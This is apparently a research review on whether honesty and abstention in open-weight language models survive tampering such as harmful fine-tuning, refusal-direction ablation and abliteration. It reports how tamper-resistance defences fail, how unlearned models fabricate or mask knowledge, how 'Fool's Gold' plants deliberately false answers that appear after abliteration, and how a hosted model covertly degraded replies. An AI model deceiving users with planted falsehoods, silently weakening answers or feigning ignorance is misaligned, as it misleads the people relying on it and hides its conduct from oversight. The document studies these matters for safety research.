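Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They subjected each model to nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, six were fine-tuning on harmful data in various forms, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test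 of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. Another model rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers were compliant, specific and convincing.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached a harmfulness above 0.74. Among the defended versions of Llama, TAR lowered the highest harmfulness by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. The CRL defence preserved the model's usefulness, but average harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning was 0.85 with or without it. After harmless fine-tuning, CRL lowered average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26.

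Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. Harmfulness with these two defences still averaged at least 0.70. The other four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models. Kuo and colleagues likewise found that simple attacks requiring few resources could defeat leading defences.

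Some defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. Tuning Booster's settings for this attack cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on one of the Llama models. These results are only partly encouraging for honesty. The people most likely to damage it are ordinary users who aren't trying to, but their training data can affect far more than 2% of examples, because every example in a typical set of questions and answers teaches the model to answer.

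*TamperBench* scores usefulness and refusal of harmful requests, so it would probably not detect that a model had stopped saying "I don't know". Such a model loses no points on a multiple-choice test. The harmfulness rating could even go up when a model fabricates, because an invented answer can be specific and convincing.

### Why most of these methods don't transfer

Filtering, sealing and the knowledge version of TAR are all meant to keep a model from having some body of knowledge, but a model doesn't need a particular body of knowledge to fabricate. Any model that can write a plausible name can invent a mayor for a town that doesn't exist, so a developer can't prevent fabrication by removing documents.

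O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. In their own tests on another group's models, those trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Fabrication seems to belong with the tendencies. (Developers could instead add examples of good conduct to the pretraining data, which is a separate approach.)

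With methods that block knowledge, a fabrication can also count as a success. Tamirisa and colleagues measure safety on hazardous subjects by the model's error rate, so a confident wrong answer scores as well as an admission of ignorance. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence designed to make the model give false answers.

To use representation noising against fabrication, a developer would have to scramble the activations for invented answers and leave those for correct answers alone. This is difficult because "The mayor is Anna Keller" is the same sentence whether or not the town exists. The difference is in the question and the information the model has about it. Scrambling the activations for unanswerable questions would be worse, because the model relies on them to abstain when it should. Representation noising made probes less accurate at detecting harmful inputs, which is acceptable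 if the aim is to prevent harmful output. The same effect on unanswerable questions would damage self-knowledge, which ordinary fine-tuning often seems to leave mostly intact.

The self-destructing approach fails because ordinary question-and-answer training would have to count as both the attack and the benign training that the defence is supposed to allow. It would count as an attack because it is one of the main things that erodes abstention. If the same data produce both gradients, their cosine similarity is 1 whatever the weights are, so training cannot lower it. A developer could try to separate the two by treating only unfamiliar facts as the attack, but then the model would break whenever somebody taught it something new.

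Sealing has a similar problem. A model presumably learns to answer every question through many of the same mechanisms by which it learns any particular answer, so sealing them could also make it harder for a hospital to teach a downloaded model new answers.

The refusal version of TAR is the most promising candidate because it preserves a behaviour rather than blocking a topic. Its gains for harm refusal were small, but a developer could adapt it to abstention.

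### What an objective for abstention would contain

The objective below is a construction for the sake of argument, not a published method. It keeps TAR's simulated attacks and changes what the developer measures afterwards. Let $\theta'=\text{attack}(\theta)$ be the weights after a simulated attack, $U$ the questions the model should decline, $K$ the questions it should answer, and $a_{\theta'}(x)$ the probability that the attacked copy abstains on question $x$. The abstention loss could be

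$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}(\theta')=-\mathbb{E}_{x\in U}\ln a_{\theta'}(x)-\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in K}\ln\bigl(1-a_{\theta'}(x)\bigr)$$

The first part is high when the attacked copy answers questions it should decline. The second is high when it declines questions it should answer, and without it a model could get a perfect score by declining everything. The number $\mu$ sets how much one mistake counts against the other. The full objective would then be

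$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\bigl[\lambda_{\text{abs}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abs}}(\theta')+\lambda_{\text{task}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta')\bigr]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the attacked copy's loss on whatever its new owner wanted to teach it. In the knowledge version of TAR, the developer wants the attacker's training to fail. In this version, most of the simulated attackers are legitimate users, so their training has to succeed, and the model has to learn every answer in their data without learning to always answer. Shen and colleagues showed that a model can learn new facts while keeping at least 95% of its abstentions, but they controlled the fine-tuning themselves. It is unknown whether any starting weights would produce this result under someone else's ordinary fine-tuning.

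Another difficulty is that a model may learn to answer questions in the list $U$. TAR can use a fixed set of harmful requests because a request for a weapon recipe remains harmful however much a model learns. But developers usually build abstention data around what a particular model can answer, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its own dosing rules. The model should decline a question about those rules before the training and answer it afterwards. If the question stays in $U$, the objective rewards the model for failing to learn the rules.

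A developer could rebuild the lists after each simulated attack by sampling the copy's answers, but this would take a lot of compute. TAR's main experiments used 750 cycles. With that many cycles, 16 checkpoints in each, and ten answers to each of 100 questions, the developer would have to sample 12 million answers.

A simpler option is to include in $U$ only questions that no training could make answerable, such as the right dose for a dog whose weight isn't given. The list would then stay fixed. However, Wagner's probes suggest that models represent whether a question has an answer separately from whether they have learned the answer. Protecting abstention on unanswerable questions might therefore do little to protect abstention on questions whose answers the model hasn't learned, which users rely on when they ask about an obscure but real person.

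The developer could also replace both lists with an answer key and score the attacked copy +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-L$ for a wrong one. This removes much of the problem, because the correct answers don't change as the model learns. To test calibration, the developer could replace this reward with the Brier score of the copy's stated confidence. But a developer's answer key can't contain the hospital's dosing rules, so it would leave abstention untested on the subject the hospital cares about most.

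It would also force the developer to choose $L$, and therefore how cautious the model should be, for every user. The copies that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with different penalties abstained at very different rates, and none of those rates is correct for all uses. Someone who checks every answer against a reference book may prefer a model that guesses, while a hospital may want one that abstains more than the developer intended. A safeguard that resists change in both directions would hinder both of them.

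Developers can justify building in harm refusals that override users' wishes because the people at risk are usually not the users themselves. That argument is weaker for abstention when the person who wants fewer abstentions will also be the one reading the answers. It applies again when the altered model answers other people's questions, but no one can tell from the weights who will read the answers.

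The last choice is which attacks to simulate. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the least compute and is probably the most common. Direction ablation is also quick to simulate. Reinforcement learning with the usual reward may damage abstention the most, but repeating even a much shortened run in every cycle would take a lot of compute.

### An untested question

A single search of research preprints on 6 December 2026 found no defence that anyone had tested on abstention or calibration after tampering. The search could easily have missed something, so such a test may exist.

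The closest results concern making a model more honest in the first place. The weight edit in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) produced more honest responses than the best alternative in all five models tested, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points on one benchmark. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports higher MASK honesty in Qwen3-14B after training guided by probes, while preserving at least 95% of the model's usefulness. Rosati and colleagues ran TruthfulQA on a model with a tamper-resistant safeguard, which scored 0.37 compared with 0.38 for the original, but they did this before any attack. Shi and colleagues repair honesty after fine-tuning has damaged it, which helps only people who know about the damage.

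A first test could use existing defended models. Researchers could fine-tune them and their undefended originals on the same ordinary questions and answers, then compare how far Refusal Δ falls in each. Hossain and colleagues designed their toolkit so that others can add evaluations, and it already includes fine-tuning on harmless data. If the defended models kept more of their abstention, researchers would also need to check that those models had learned the new material as well as the originals did, since a model that resists all training would also keep its abstention.

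## Whether honesty trained earlier or more broadly lasts longer

A developer could try to teach honesty in a way that makes it harder to lose, instead of adding a defence to a finished model. A language model first learns to predict a very large amount of ordinary text during pretraining. Post-training then uses far less data to teach it to act as an assistant, and this is usually when it learns to say "I don't know". Some researchers expect a behaviour to last longer if the model learns it during pretraining, in many more contexts. Others hope to make good behaviour part of a general character, which might be harder to remove than a single habit.

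A behaviour can look more durable only because the model showed more of it before fine-tuning. Suppose one model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and another declines 60%, and fine-tuning lowers both rates by 40 percentage points. The first model still declines more often, at 50% against 20%, but its honesty was no harder to remove.

### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to expect that behaviours added in post-training won't last. It proposes that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining after they are fine-tuned. The theory treats training as a form of data compression in which the larger dataset, usually the pretraining data, has more influence on the model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for pretraining and about 4 billion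 for supervised fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1.

The theory predicts that pretrained models will resist alignment in the first place. The researchers tested this by comparing versions of a model from successive stages of training. For every model and dataset they tried, training a later version on the earlier stage's data gave a lower loss than training the earlier version on the later stage's data. Some of that difference could be because the earlier stage's text is easier to predict.

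The theory also predicts that an aligned model will revert quickly when someone fine-tunes it in the opposite direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) recounts that models trained on more aligned examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster. If honesty works the same way, extra "I don't know" examples could make a model more honest at release without making that honesty last longer.

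*Continual Safety Alignment* adds that fine-tuning examples trigger the return most when their answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. For a model that abstains, such examples should include obscure questions paired with specific answers. This fits the earlier evidence that unfamiliar examples do the most to teach a model to fabricate.

Elasticity can't explain everything that fine-tuning does to honesty. Abstention tends to improve early in post-training, so a return to pretrained behavior should reduce it, and fine-tuning often does. But pretrained models are usually better calibrated than the chat models built from them, so that return should improve calibration. Wang and colleagues instead found that fine-tuning on familiar material made a model more overconfident.

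### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

If models do return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, a developer could change that behavior by changing the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and often described an AI that considered a misaligned action and decided against it.

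The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. These are the results before post-training:

| Change to the training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
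| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 34% for the unchanged model.

Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, as someone might do to make a model more capable. The models made misaligned choices about as often as they had before this fine-tuning, with no sign of elasticity (a return toward pretrained behavior).

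The result from Tice and colleagues is encouraging, but the rate of misaligned choices stayed steady through fine-tuning regardless of what the model had read in pretraining. The model pretrained on aligned documents stayed better because it started better, so the experiment doesn't show that early training slows the loss of alignment. The fine-tuning was also a mild test, since programming exercises give a model no reason to prefer misaligned choices. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data does more damage to abstention. Tice and colleagues didn't measure abstention or calibration, so it is unknown whether either would have survived the fine-tuning.

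By contrast, the aligned documents gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. All four models showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice.

The documents also worked when added late. Models trained on them only in a short final stage of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout.

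### A persona present from the start

Timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment discussed the preceding passage in light of a written constitution of 35 articles, some on honesty. The main models had 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on the comments throughout pretraining, one only in the final stage, and others not at all. All then had the same post-training on data written in the voice of the comments.

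On multiple-choice questions about the constitution, the model trained with comments throughout scored 66.7%, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary model. On separate moral dilemmas, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often. Adding comments only in the final stage improved either result only slightly.

The dilemmas are relevant to honesty but not to abstention. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Models trained on comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice above other values, while the rest put learning and creativity first. Deception was among the risks that fell most. But in smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter models, the comments did not change which values came first.

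Minder and colleagues then ablated the refusal direction from the models' weights. This broke harm refusal in every model, and refusal dropped most in those trained with comments. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas also got worse, but models trained with comments from the start still scored best.

In a separate test, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat template used in post-training with five sample exchanges between a user and an assistant, without changing the weights. Harm refusals collapsed again, while the scores for values barely changed.

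They conclude that values are more deeply embedded than refusals and harder to remove, but part of this difference may come from the tests. They measured refusals in the models' written replies, but measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, where refusing was impossible. Suppressing the usual opening of a refusal could therefore sharply lower the refusal score while barely changing the values score. Abstention and hedging also appear in written replies, so they may be as vulnerable as refusals. The five sample exchanges might also encourage a model to answer, since they all gave direct answers to easy questions.

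Minder and colleagues also trained the finished models on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry, which is closer to what an ordinary user might do. Some of the apparent damage arose only because the models had become less likely to answer with a single letter. Even with prompts reworded to elicit a choice, the model that had seen comments from the start scored only about 56% on the constitution. The ordinary model scored lower after the same chemistry training, but had scored roughly the same before it.

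Chemistry training also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training largely prevented both kinds of damage.

### When the user controls the fine-tuning

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare early and late training more directly in *Beyond Safe Data*, though they study harm refusal rather than honesty. They taught models to label their own text "Safe" or "Unsafe" every hundred words or so, and to stop writing when the text was unsafe. One version learned this in both pretraining and post-training, and another only in post-training.

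The habit survived harmless fine-tuning in both versions. Under harmful fine-tuning, the version that learned it only in post-training soon lost it, while the version that started earlier kept it for longer. This supports the case for starting early, but the earlier version also had far more training on the habit, so the timing, the amount of training, or both could explain the difference.

These tests assumed that a company controlled both the fine-tuning and the model's later use. The company could mix about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and change the chat template so that every reply began with a safety label. Nobody can impose either measure on a downloaded model. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, the rate of harmful compliance after harmless fine-tuning rose from 0% to 20.75%. After harmful fine-tuning, it rose from 7% to 79.5%, about the same rate as for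 models that had never learned to label their text.

Teaching abstention in pretraining would raise a further problem because models know different things. A document about an AI that doesn't know who wrote a particular novel would be wrong for a model that had learned the answer from other training text. Developers could use unanswerable questions or describe the general habit of checking what one knows, but post-training might still have to connect that habit to each model's self-knowledge.

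Trying this need not cost much by the standards of AI research. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch cost about $35,000, and they generated roughly a billion tokens of synthetic documents for about $500. Their models and those of Minder and colleagues are publicly available, so researchers could also run the abstention test suggested for defended models on them.

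### Rewarding broad traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding a broad set of good traits makes a model harder to corrupt. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits and generated conversations that tested those traits in fields such as health, law and education. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model had the same amount of reinforcement learning on the usual data alone.

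Two of the traits are close to the honesty behaviours that tampering weakens. The score for truthfulness, defined as making the strongest claim the evidence supports, rose from 0.371 in the comparison model to 0.542. The score for "metacognitive transparency", which means showing one's assumptions and uncertainty, rose from 0.323 to 0.467. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including MASK. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations brought no significant gain on a representative set of ten evaluations, so the improvement seems to come from rewarding the traits.

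Jagadeesh and colleagues measured those gains before trying to undo them, then used other evaluations to see what survived. In one test, they left the weights unchanged and prompted the model to act as a bad medical adviser, for example by making overconfident claims. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the comparison model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, a loss 0.132 smaller than the comparison model's (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). A prompt asking for careful advice that acknowledged uncertainty helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become harder to instruct.

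They also tested changing the weights, by fine-tuning models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This time they compared against a model from before any reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Loss, model before reinforcement learning | Loss, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
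| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model did lose less, which is evidence of durability that a lead alone would not provide. But Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have the same effect. A fairer test would apply the same fine-tuning to the comparison model from the prompt experiment.

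Protection was also much weaker on health, the subject of the harmful fine-tuning, than on general alignment. Question-and-answer training works directly against abstention, so the modest protection on the two health evaluations is probably a better guide to how well abstention would survive such training than the large protection on the others.

Honesty could be harder to preserve when later training rewards only accuracy. Minder and colleagues leave open whether their persona would survive later reinforcement learning, and Tice and colleagues did not test that kind of training either. None of these projects measured abstention or calibration after changing a model's weights.

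### Giving an open-weight model a character

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave 11 characters to each of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They first described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model wrote example replies in character, and the smaller model learned to prefer these to its own. The smaller model then generated 12,000 texts for further training by writing about itself and conversing with itself.

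The characters held up well against changes to the conversation. In one test, the original model gave the first reply, and the character-trained model responded when the user asked for more. A classifier identified which character the follow-up expressed with an F1 of 0.95 for Llama, compared with 0.79 for a version without the self-written texts. The characters also mostly persisted when the models were told to stop role-playing. Maiya and colleagues did not test whether the characters would persist after further fine-tuning or direction ablation.

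Training a model to adopt a candid character did not reliably make it better at rejecting misconceptions. One of the 11 characters was an ethical assistant that tells hard truths. Training on this character lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 54.7 to 47.9 and Llama's from 45.9 to 42.9, while Gemma's barely changed.

The same method can also make a model less truthful. Training in a character whose advice sounded helpful but could mislead lowered all three models' TruthfulQA scores to between 34 and 36. Because the training starts from a released chat model and adds only a small set of weights, someone could use it to replace an honest character with a dishonest one. An honest character might slow that down, but Maiya and colleagues didn't test this, since they trained each character on an ordinary chat model and never on top of another character.

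## Safeguards that make a model less honest

Some protections against misuse make a model less honest, either as a side effect or by design. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may cause it to make up answers on that subject. Another defence is to train the model to give false answers after someone strips its refusals, so that this person can't rely on what it writes.

### What a model writes about knowledge it has lost

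Unlearning means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, such as facts useful for making biological weapons, while keeping the rest. Developers usually judge it by whether the model now fails questions on the subject. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also looked at what the model writes instead. When asked about a painkiller withdrawn from the market for severe heart risks, one model made up a description of it.

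Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest if the model consistently admits that it doesn't know the forgotten subject and stays useful and honest on everything else. They count an answer about the forgotten subject as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the lost knowledge, fabricates a substitute, or says it doesn't know and then drops that claim under mild questioning. But a correct reconstruction is a failure to forget rather than a form of dishonesty, because the answer is true.

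To test whether an "I don't know" lasts, they ask a question and, if the model declines, follow up with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model passes if it says yes or declines again. The rate after two rounds is

$$\text{declined twice}=\text{share declined at first}\times\text{share of those that survive the follow-up}$$

The experiment used about 1,200 biology questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. The results below are for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model. RMU and BLUR scramble the model's activations on the unwanted subject, while ME+GD trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on that subject. The methods in the last three rows add a step that teaches the model to decline to answer.

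| Method | Declined at first | Declined twice | Survived the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

RMU removed knowledge without training the model to say it lacked that knowledge. The program used to detect refusals misclassified 2.3% of other replies as refusals, so a measured refusal rate of 1.4% is practically zero.

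Training on "I don't know" without scrambling anything first has the opposite problem. In an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model declined 15.0% of open questions, up from 5.9%, but it declined again at the follow-up in only 35% of those cases, compared with 94% before training. Multiplying these rates gives 5.3% of questions declined both times, slightly less than the original model's 5.6%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to mask its knowledge.

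However, some of the apparent false ignorance may be mislabeled ordinary refusal. The training replies included statements such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism," which refuse because of potential harm and don't claim ignorance. A model that declined for that reason could truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it was sure it didn't know, and the test would count this as a failure.

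Gu and colleagues propose a method called ReVa. They recorded the unlearned model's average activations on 20 questions it couldn't answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has, and then trained the model to produce similar activations on the forgotten subject. This worked only after scrambling. Without scrambling, the model declined about 2% of questions and kept its knowledge.

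Even with ReVa, the model admitted ignorance less often as questions were reworded, and its refusal rate fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds. The model has already lost most of the relevant knowledge, so a persistent user will probably get a fabrication. Gu and colleagues did not study in depth whether any of these methods hold up under further fine-tuning.

### False answers as a defence

Gu and colleagues also object to unlearning methods that replace a forgotten fact with a plausible false one, because they consider this more misleading than admitting uncertainty. *Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, uses such falsehoods as a defence. It assumes that people with the weights will succeed in removing refusals, and aims to make the resulting answers untrustworthy.

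The idea comes from computer security, where defenders have long planted fake files and passwords for intruders to find. Hosted services can do something similar with programs outside the model. *HoneyTrap* (2026) gives suspected attackers vague replies that seem to show progress, and *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) returns harmless text that looks harmful. Anyone who downloads a model can discard such programs, so Russinovich put the deception in the weights.

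During training, the developer simulates abliteration and teaches the model to give false answers to dangerous requests in that state only. These answers match the tone, format and length of real ones and contain no disclaimers or hedges. Other parts of the training keep the model's refusals and harmless answers before abliteration close to the original model's. The released model refuses dangerous requests as usual. After abliteration it answers them fluently, but often with a critical detail wrong.

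Russinovich showed in a harmless experiment that training can tie a behaviour to the attack in this way. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to begin its replies to certain prompts with a marker phrase. With training under simulated abliteration, the probability of the marker rose from 0.5% in the released model to 99.98% after real abliteration. With ordinary training, it fell from 78% to 0.1%. The method is similar to the one Gloaguen and colleagues used to plant dormant behaviours, except that the developer plants the behaviour instead of an attacker. Russinovich acknowledges that someone could misuse it to plant misleading behaviour.

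### How wrong and how convincing the answers are

Russinovich tested eight models on dangerous chemical and biological requests. A judge model checked the answers for fatal flaws, meaning errors that would make a procedure fail as written without a layperson knowing why. A separate automated grader scored how good answers looked, from 0 to 1, on a different set of requests. All the figures are for abliterated models.

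| Model | Fatally flawed, no defence | Fatally flawed, with decoys | Apparent quality, no defence → decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 20% | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 0.78 → 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | 0.89 → 0.72 |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 0.98 → 0.80 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | 0.99 → 0.82 |
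| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | 0.84 → 0.75 |

The defence met its own standard on seven of the eight models, failing only on the smallest. The false answers looked only slightly worse than real ones, except in Qwen3.5-27B, where they looked better.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. A human expert agreed with 85.7% of the judge's fatal verdicts, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers the judge had passed. If these rates apply equally to both kinds of model, a measured rate $f$ corresponds to a corrected rate of

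$$0.857f+0.404(1-f)=0.404+0.453f$$

Every gap between the two columns then shrinks to 45% of its original size. For Qwen3-14B, it falls from 71 points to 32. The judge seems to have missed more flaws in the undefended models' answers than in the defended models', so the true gap could be even smaller.

When asked to check its own answers, the abliterated Qwen3-14B flagged correct and false details alike, so it couldn't identify the false ones. A probe on its activations separated flawed answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with at most 0.66 in undefended models. Much of that signal may be style, because a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.927. Still, the model contains information about which answers are bad, and that information doesn't reach the user. This gap is part of the safeguard's design, whereas in the cases of accidental damage it was a fault to repair.

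### Where the protection runs out

Someone can sometimes extract the truth from a model even when a high proportion of its answers are flawed, because correct details tend to recur across many answers while false ones may vary. By combining 64 answers to each of 24 test requests, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8% of the requests from the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 75% from the undefended model. The same approach succeeded on 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B, which the paper calls an important failure.

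Outside information also weakens the defence. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on another model's answers to dangerous questions cut the rate of fatal flaws in its own answers from 83% to 30%. The decoys don't appear when someone gets past the refusals with a prompt instead of changing the weights. They also protect a model only if they are in its first release, since an attacker who can download an undefended version has no reason to use the defended one.

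Rewarding a model for complying, without checking whether its answers were correct, didn't help the attacker much. When Russinovich used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B this way, the model scored well on compliance, but more than half its answers to dangerous requests still had fatal flaws. An attacker who measured only compliance would think the training had worked.

### Who receives the decoys

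The case for decoys is strongest when the person asking intends harm, has no other source and would lose time and money by acting on a bad answer. Lying to such a person may be easier to justify than helping them. But the model can't tell who has altered it or why, and many people who use altered copies aren't attackers.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack. But experts also described legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research, and one said that law enforcement might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. A police trainer who asked a decoy model for a realistic scenario could get one that wouldn't work, and might prepare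 for the wrong threat.

Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) that the top 5% of providers of altered models accounted for more than 60% of downloads. If one of these providers abliterates a defended model without knowing it is defended, the model's false answers could therefore reach many people.

The false answers also spread beyond the intended subjects. *Fool's Gold* trained models to give decoy answers to chemical and biological requests, but after abliteration, the defended Qwen3-14B also gave fatally flawed answers to 84% of requests for other harmful procedures, compared with 21% without the defence. Requests for persuasive writing, which contain no procedure to falsify, were largely unaffected.

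The defence had less effect on answers to harmless questions. Russinovich tested seven of the models on questions about ordinary laboratory protocols. After abliteration, the defence lowered the share of correct answers by 2.9 percentage points on average. In gpt-oss-20b, it lowered that share by 9.8 points and raised the share of specific wrong answers by 6.2 points. The defence raised wrong answers in that model by about 5 points even before abliteration, so someone who never altered the model would also get more fabrications.

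A false procedure can also be dangerous. An audit rated 6.9% of the defended models' outputs as potentially more hazardous than the true answer, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Hazardous instructions could harm neighbours and emergency workers as well as the person following them.

Russinovich has not released any defended model, and says a release would need a notice warning that altered copies may state falsehoods confidently. The notice wouldn't necessarily defeat the defence, because an attacker who knows about the decoys still can't easily tell which answers are false. But it may not reach the people who need it, because whoever uploads an altered copy can leave it out.

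### Decoys, inability and open refusal

Open refusal is the most honest way to withhold help because users learn that the model won't answer, so they can look elsewhere. But abliteration removes the refusal in minutes.

Inability lasts longer because a model trained on filtered data, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, has little dangerous knowledge to recover. But a model can lack knowledge without indicating it, as happens with RMU, so inability is honest only when the model also abstains. BLUR with ReVa comes closest to combining the two. If someone then removes the abstention, the model will probably make up answers about the missing subject, much as it would with decoys, although nobody trained it to deceive.

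Decoys have two practical advantages over inability. A developer can add them after pretraining, and the model keeps its knowledge of the subject. In the tests, scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry did not fall by more than chance would explain. A toxicologist would lose less with the released model than with one that had forgotten the field, but people using altered copies would get unreliable answers.

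Hidden safeguards in a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, led to a dispute in June 2026. The model's original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described measures that would, without telling the user, make the model less effective at building frontier language models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Such covert degradation need not involve false statements, but it also left users unable to tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one.

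Anthropic reversed the policy within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now says that the apps send such requests to a weaker model and tell the user which model answered. The company also promised to give developers using the programming interface a reason with each refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic could change the policy for every user at once, but a developer who released an open-weight model with decoys could not remove them from copies people had already downloaded.

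## How much harm a confidently fabricating model does

Someone who removes a model's harm refusals usually wants an answer the model would have withheld, and other people bear much of the risk. Removing abstention mainly endangers whoever believes the model's answers, who may be the person who altered it or someone who doesn't know it was altered.

The harm from removing safeguards can be severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This kind of harm usually requires someone who intends it. A fabrication does harm whenever somebody believes it and acts on it, so harm from fabrication is probably far more common. Most cases are minor, such as a wrong date in an essay, but some are serious, such as a wrong drug dose. Nobody seems to have measured the two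 kinds of harm on a common scale.

The models that Kabir and Tiganj retrained to comply with harmful requests also fabricated answers to almost every question about something nonexistent. The fabrication makes these models less useful to an attacker but more dangerous to an ordinary user who downloads the same copy.

Sometimes no person reads the answer before it takes effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when several models work in a chain, their confidence determines whether the system acts, asks the user or stops. An overconfident mistake by one model passes straight into the next step.

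### A thousand questions

Suppose a user asks a model 1,000 questions. It answers 700 correctly, abstains on 200 and gets 100 wrong. It has given 800 answers, of which 12.5% are false:

$$\frac{100}{700+100}=12.5\%$$

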